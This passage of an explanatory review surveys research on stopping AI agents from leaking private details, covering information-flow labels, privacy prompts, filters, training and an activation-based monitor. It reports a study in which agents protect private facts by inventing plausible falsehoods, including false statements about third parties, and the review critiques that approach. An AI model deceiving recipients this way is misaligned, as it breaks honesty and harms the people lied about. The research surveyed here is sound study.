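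Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, measured how far a system's layout can limit label creep. They simulated teams of agents, without using a language model, and counted the share of tool calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one. In tasks of 20 calls, four of which introduced sensitive data, sending every message through a central coordinator raised that share by about 5 percentage points compared with direct connections. Giving the sensitive calls to particular agents reduced the spread. Using more agents also reduced it, but could add many more connections to monitor. No layout prevented label creep altogether, so the researchers conclude that systems also need ways to declassify information.

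A program could instead estimate which inputs influenced each output and drop the other labels. On an agent built with a small Qwen model, *Sightline* (2026) removed half of the unnecessary labels, with misses in 3.9% of episodes. This would make an assistant considerably more useful, but it replaces a firm guarantee with a probability, and Sam's label might be wrongly dropped.

*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) keeps the cautious labels and gives the agent approved ways around a block. The agent can read restricted material in a temporary copy of the conversation and bring back only an answer in a fixed form. A registered program can remove the private part of a document. An authorised person or program can also approve one exact call, but the label stays unchanged, so the next call needs its own approval. With these options, agents scored 64.2% to 91% on utility across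 the test settings, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. The researchers tested their own system under controlled conditions, and the corresponding author works for Archestra, an agent-software company.

Kravchenko and colleagues also found a gap in checks that consider only what the agent has read so far. One of their test tools reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single step. The agent hasn't seen the ledger before the call, so a check of its current label wouldn't stop the email. Their system therefore works out what the label would be after the call and checks that instead.

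A release can also be too broad. *Agent libOS* (2026) cites a classification of release rules by what information they release, who may release it, where and when. A narrow rule might let the calendar program tell this client that Sam is busy from 10 to 11 on Thursday, while the two sides are arranging the meeting. None of these systems can control what the recipient does with the information afterwards. The client's computer doesn't enforce Sam's label, and the client can forward the email to anyone.

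### Text with several owners

Labels work best when data arrives in separate fields. A calendar program can put Sam's busy hour in one field and the reason in another, and label each differently. But Dana may have typed everything in one note: "Sam at hospital 10–11, his sister says it's serious, don't drop below the usual price." That note contains information from Sam, his sister and the employer, and software that labels the whole field has to apply all their restrictions to every word.

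A model could divide the note into parts, but it might do so badly. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats deciding which parts of a context window to label separately as an open challenge, because a model processes its input as one stream that may mix several sources. Even a good division wouldn't stop people from drawing inferences. According to *MNC* (2026), when agents control access fact by fact, others can still infer a substantial amount from the agents' internal messages.

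Software also needs a way to guess who owns a text when nobody has labelled it. For emails, Costa and colleagues suggest that the permitted readers could be the sender and the recipients. This rule is practical and usually matches what people expect, but it protects the data subject only if they sent or received the email. If Sam's sister emailed Dana about his illness, the permitted readers would be the sister and Dana. Sam would not be allowed to read the message and would have no say in what happened to it.

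### Who writes the policy

In Microsoft's design, the company that runs a tool can supply labels with its data and a policy for each of its tools. This could help the vendor of Dana's customer database. A label could stop the assistant from sending a record outside the company, whereas a licence notice inside the record is just text for the model to interpret. The vendor would still depend on the employer to run software that respects its labels. To connect a new service through Microsoft's experimental gateway, a developer also has to describe the format of each tool's results, write a function that passes labels along, and choose or write a policy.

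The employer would probably write most of the remaining rules, since it chooses the assistant and employs the administrators. That is reasonable for information about its own prices. But for information about Sam's health, the employer would have the most control over the software and also decide how far the software protected Sam from the employer.

Shim and colleagues give the data subject a larger role. In their system, the subject of a record keeps a list of trusted recipients, which at first contains only the subject. The software always allows messages to people on this list and always blocks messages to those on a separate list of untrusted recipients. For everyone else, a second model compares the message with the protected records and allows it only if the two are unrelated. Sam's wishes would count directly under this system, but the last step depends on a model's judgement. The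 second model might also block "unavailable 10 to 11", because it is clearly related to the appointment.

Few people would want to write a policy for every remark they make to a colleague, so most labels would come from defaults. An employer could set the calendar to treat any medical detail in a note as belonging to the colleague it names, and to let only that colleague and the person who typed the note read it. If Dana then asked the assistant to give the client the reason, the software could ask Sam whether to allow it.

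## Do prompts, filters and training make agents more discreet?

A label on Sam's appointment helps only if someone has added it and the employer runs software that follows it. Most notes in Dana's calendar will have no label, so a lot still depends on the assistant's judgement. Employers and developers can try to improve that judgement with instructions, filters or further training. Each of these needs a definition of what is sensitive, and people in Sam's position rarely provide it.

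### Privacy instructions

The easiest remedy is to add a few sentences to the agent's standing instructions telling it to respect people's privacy. Tamber and colleagues tried this on the 200 PrivacyAlign scenarios they had held out for testing. GPT-5.5's leak rate fell from 23.3% to 14.5%, and it omitted relevant information about as often as before. Claude Opus 4.7's leak rate fell from 34.1% to 22.8%, but the share of its messages that omitted something relevant rose from 10.8% to 16.5%. Qwen3-4B, a small model, leaked in 63% of scenarios with or without the added instructions.

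A general instruction like this doesn't specify what is private, so the model falls back on its own definition. It can also make an agent share less of everything. In CIMemories, Mireshghallah and colleagues found that models told to protect privacy tended to share everything or nothing. Gupta and colleagues saw a milder version of this in PiSAs, their benchmark of decisions that coworkers make through shared agents. When GPT-5.6 Sol agents worked through a coordinator, the strictest instruction cut the share of inappropriate facts they passed on from 45.6% to 17.6%, but it also cut the share of needed facts they gathered from 87.5% to 55.4%.

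Warnings about particular facts did little to stop agents from sharing them. In PiSAs tasks about assigning software work, a single agent shared 18.0% of the inappropriate facts. When Gupta and colleagues added notes that the details were sensitive, the rate was 16.5%, a difference within the margin of error. When they instead supplied a version of each useful fact without the private detail, the rate fell to 4.9%. Dana's employer would therefore do better to have the calendar supply "unavailable 10 to 11" than to have it supply the medical reason marked as confidential.

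### Filters

A filter checks information before it reaches the agent or before the agent sends it out. Bagdasarian, Yi and colleagues proposed an early version, AirGapAgent, in 2024. One model passes on only the user data that the task needs, so the agent that deals with outsiders never holds the rest and can't be tricked into revealing it. Information counts as sensitive only if the task doesn't need it, so Sam's medical reason would get through if Dana asked the assistant to explain the clash.

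*Privacy in Action* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examines why models leak facts that they recognise as private. The reasoning that a model wrote before it leaked was about finishing the task and rarely mentioned privacy, even though the instructions did. The paper's remedy, PrivacyChecker, is a longer prompt that makes privacy part of the task. The model first lists every flow of information the task might involve, using the five parameters of contextual integrity. It then answers yes or no to each flow, with a short reason, and leaves out or makes less specific any information it has decided not to share.

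Wang and colleagues tested this on PrivacyLens, against a baseline that already included a general privacy instruction. GPT-4o's leak rate fell from 33.1% to 8.3% and DeepSeek-R1's from 36.1% to 7.3%. The researchers report an overall reduction of over 75% across diverse models, but in their figures only DeepSeek-R1 improved by that much. GPT-4o fell just short, and the other six configurations improved by between 39% and 68%. The loss of helpfulness was small on this test. GPT-4o's score, for example, fell from 2.69 to 2.45 on a scale from 0 to 3.

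Without the step of writing the answers down, one Qwen model's leak rate rose from 15.9% to 30.6%. But the same model lists the information flows, judges them and writes the message, so nothing outside it enforces the answers. Of DeepSeek-R1's 36 remaining leaks, 18 were disclosures it had judged acceptable, and 11 were disclosures it had judged unacceptable but made anyway.

The benefit also varies with the task. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* reports tests in which OpenAI's o3 used working tools such as Gmail instead of reading a record of earlier steps. PrivacyChecker cut leaks from 24.3% to 6.7% with two tools, but only from 28.6% to 16.7% with three.

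By default, PrivacyChecker relies on the model's judgment of what is appropriate. An employer can add a written guideline, and Wang and colleagues tried one based on US privacy law. It lowered GPT-4o's leak rate by another percentage point but did not change the Qwen model's. A guideline could include the office's norm about colleagues' health details, but the model would still have to recognize that the norm applied.

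Another kind of filter rewrites text. In *Privasis*, Kim, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) generated 1.4 million fictional records, such as medical notes and text messages, and used them to train small models to remove or blur details as instructed. For instance, the models can delete a date or change "March 3rd" to "early March". The largest has about four billion parameters, which is small enough to run on a user's own device. It fully succeeded on 72.5% of ordinary test records, slightly more than OpenAI's o3, but on only 12.4% of a harder set, compared with 13.1% for GPT-5.

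When the cleaner is in use, whoever writes its instruction decides what counts as sensitive. A language model had some influence earlier, because Kim and colleagues had one rate the sensitivity of each detail and chose the training examples partly by those ratings.

### Training

*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (Lan, 2026) describes using reinforcement learning to teach contextual integrity. Lan and his co-authors automatically generated about 700 examples, each listing the details the task required and the details to withhold. A reply scored well if it contained the required text and none of the restricted text.

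The researchers first tried prompting models to work out what to withhold before answering. According to Microsoft, this cut a small Mistral model's leak rate on PrivacyLens from 47.9% to 28.8%, but its helpfulness fell from 1.78 to 1.17. After reinforcement learning, it leaked in 31.1% of cases and its helpfulness rose to 1.84. Two Qwen models also leaked much less after training. A Llama model did not improve, though it had leaked relatively little before training and was not very helpful.

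Like the text search in Harness-MU, this scoring can miss a paraphrase. Its definition of "sensitive" comes from the language model that wrote the lists.

Tamber and colleagues based their training on human judgments instead. For each scenario, the model being trained writes four messages. A frozen copy of the model is given what annotators wrote about two other messages for that scenario, then compares each pair of these four messages, scoring each comparison from −2 to +2. A message's reward is its average score against the other three. Messages far shorter than the examples lose points, because an agent could otherwise avoid leaks by writing almost nothing.

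They trained three small models this way. The best, a four-billion-parameter version of Nvidia's Nemotron, leaked in 28.6% of test scenarios, down from 56.1% before training. The share of messages that neither leaked nor omitted anything relevant rose from 19.1% to 32.6%. When the researchers trained the same model with Lan's text-matching reward, its leak rate fell to 38.3%, but it left out relevant information more often, so only 21.9% of its messages avoided both faults.

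This training builds in the judgments of PrivacyAlign's paid annotators. Tamber and colleagues warn that it may give too little weight to the views of people from other backgrounds, and that a single reward can hide legitimate disagreement. Dana's assistant might learn whether most annotators would object to telling a client about a colleague's appointment, but not whether Sam minds.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, use a different test of sensitivity, which is whether the other side could exploit the information. During training, the agent negotiates or makes a request on behalf of its principal, and a second model plays the other party. The second model sees only the conversation and tries to reconstruct the principal's private facts. Each fact i has a weight wᵢ from 1 to 3 for how damaging it would be, and a score sᵢ from 0 to 1 for how much of it the opponent could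 recover. The leakage L and the reward R are

L = (w₁s₁ + … + wₘsₘ) / (w₁ + … + wₘ)

R = U − 0.5L,

where U measures how well the agent advanced its task. Suppose Dana's assistant is protecting the employer's lowest price, with a weight of 3, and a deadline, with a weight of 1. If the opponent recovers two-thirds of the information about the price and nothing about the deadline, L is 0.5. If the assistant also completes its task, U is 1 and the reward is 0.75.

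Leakage fell by 31 to 44 percentage points in single-reply exchanges, and the models also got better at their tasks. The opponent did not learn during training, so a more persistent negotiator might still extract more. This approach suits commercial secrets because it catches hints as well as outright statements, but it protects the principal rather than the data subject. If mentioning Sam's illness won the client's sympathy and helped Dana close a sale, the reward would not discourage the disclosure.

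### Three remedies on the same tasks

Each group measured its remedy differently, so PiSAs provides the most useful comparison. Gupta and colleagues applied PrivacyChecker and the Privasis cleaner to text written by GPT-5.6 Sol, and replaced Sol with the small PrivacyAlign model in a separate test. The table shows results for a single agent with access to everyone's information, under the strictest privacy instruction.

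| System | Inappropriate facts shared | Needed facts gathered | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol alone | 24.8% | 97.0% | 73.7% |
| Sol with PrivacyChecker | 6.2% | 77.9% | 76.9% |
| Sol with Privasis | 5.9% | 74.6% | 43.1% |
| PrivacyAlign model | 76.2% | 75.1% | 37.0% |

The comparison may overstate the filters' effects, because the figures for Sol alone come from the main experiment, while the filters ran on a sample of scenarios. It suggests that either filter removes about three-quarters of the inappropriate sharing and loses about a fifth of the needed facts. But in a separate run on 36 scenarios with the same instruction, Sol without a filter shared only 6.5% of the inappropriate facts and gathered 81.4% of the needed ones. If the filters ran on similar scenarios, they added almost nothing to the instruction. Their effect also looks small without any privacy instruction,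 since Sol alone shared 20.0% of the inappropriate facts in the 36-scenario run, compared with 16.1% with PrivacyChecker and 17.7% with Privasis.

The filters differed more in their effect on the agent's usefulness. Sol made about as many correct decisions with PrivacyChecker as without it, but far fewer with Privasis. For the result in the table, Privasis received a one-sentence description of the task and a general request to remove unnecessary private details. When the researchers wrote rules for each type of task, correct decisions rose to 65.7% and leaks stayed about the same, so an employer using a filter like Privasis would need to put some work into its instructions.

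When the agents worked as a team, neither filter reduced how often facts reached a colleague who shouldn't have them, so either would be a poor way to stop Frank's agent from learning why Sam was away.

The PrivacyAlign model's poor result does not show that training fails in general, because the table compares this four-billion-parameter model with a far more capable one rather than with itself before training. Training roughly halved its leaks on the kind of task it had practised. The PiSAs task was also unfamiliar. The model had been trained to write one message for one user, but on PiSAs it had to select facts from a whole team's information, and violations in its notes were counted. Gupta and colleagues think the model's small size probably explains the result. A fairer test would be to run a large model on PiSAs before and after training, but Tamber and colleagues lacked the computing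 power to train one.

In teams run by a coordinator, the same model shared only 1.3% of the inappropriate facts, but it also gathered only 2.4% of the needed ones.

### Monitoring the model's internal activity

Filters that call a second model at every step add cost and delay. Das and Fioretto (2026), in *NeuroFilter*, propose a cheaper check that uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They collect activations from ordinary requests and from requests that seek an improper disclosure, then fit a set of weights w that separates the two. For a new request with activations a, the filter computes

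s = a · w

and flags the request if s exceeds a threshold. This takes very little computation because the model has to produce the activations anyway. To catch someone who approaches a secret through a series of innocent questions, the filter also tracks how the activations drift over the conversation.

Das and Fioretto report that the filter accurately separates proper from improper requests. Whoever deploys it defines what is improper, through a directive that lists which facts each role may receive. The directive might let a doctor, but not an insurance agent, learn a diagnosis. They also found that the pattern of activations for an improper request differs between settings, so a filter fitted for a clinic might not work in a sales office. An employer that rents a model over the internet usually can't see its activations, so it would need the provider to run the filter.

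NeuroFilter's main limitation for Dana's assistant is that it screens requests for bad intent. It might catch a client who was trying to learn the lowest price. But a client who asks whether a meeting can move to 10 o'clock has no bad intent, so the filter would let the request through, and the assistant could still volunteer Sam's medical reason.

### Vague answers and false ones

An agent can share some information without disclosing everything. In *Say Something Else*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026) compared three ways for an agent to protect a private fact: leaving it out, describing it more vaguely, or replacing it with a plausible falsehood. In the third case, an agent requesting time off for a user's job interview might tell the user's manager that the user is attending a training session. The researchers tested seven models on 792 scenarios, with another model playing the recipient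 and asking two follow-up questions.

Vague answers did worst. They hinted at the subject and sounded evasive, and after the follow-up questions an observer could identify the exact fact 11.8 percentage points more often than after the first message. The increase was 8.3 points when the agent left the fact out and 3.9 when it made something up. Xiao and colleagues combined privacy and usefulness into one score,

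(1 − leakage) × usefulness,

on which falsehoods averaged 0.764, omission 0.730, no protection 0.694 and vagueness 0.664.

These results support lying less strongly than they appear to. Omission leaked the least overall with all seven models, and falsehoods came out ahead only because they scored higher for usefulness. That measure includes how satisfied the recipient seems, and a recipient who believes a lie has no reason to be dissatisfied. The instructions for omission also banned phrases such as "I'd rather keep that private", so agents had to avoid the subject without admitting it, which probably made them sound evasive. An open refusal to discuss something might have done better, but the study didn't test one.

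Xiao and colleagues call the method managing disclosure rather than deception, because users alter only facts about themselves and recipients still learn what they need to act on. They compare it to telling a manager about "a personal appointment" instead of a therapy session. But that description is true and merely less specific, whereas the training session never happened. They exclude cases where the recipient needs the truth, such as medical care and legal proceedings.

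Their main example breaks the limit to facts about the user, because the agent's false statements are about other people. Someone's partner asks the agent about a colleague who mishandled confidential files, and the agent replies that the partner has the wrong name and blames an invented employee for a lesser mistake. A real employee could easily share the invented name.

Sam's case would break the same limit, since the assistant would be lying about Sam on Dana's behalf. If it said Sam was at a training course, the client might ask him about it on Thursday, and he would have to go along with the story or expose it. A developer that wants its models to be honest with everyone, as Anthropic does, could not allow this even if Dana asked for it. In this study, the scenario defines what is sensitive by listing what the user wants to hide, but Sam might rather the client knew the truth than have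 a story invented for him.

"Sam isn't free at 10" avoids the problem because it is true and gives the client enough information to choose another time. If the client then asks whether Sam is all right, the assistant could say it would rather let Sam answer that. The client might guess that something is wrong, which a convincing lie would have prevented, but Sam could still decide what to tell them.
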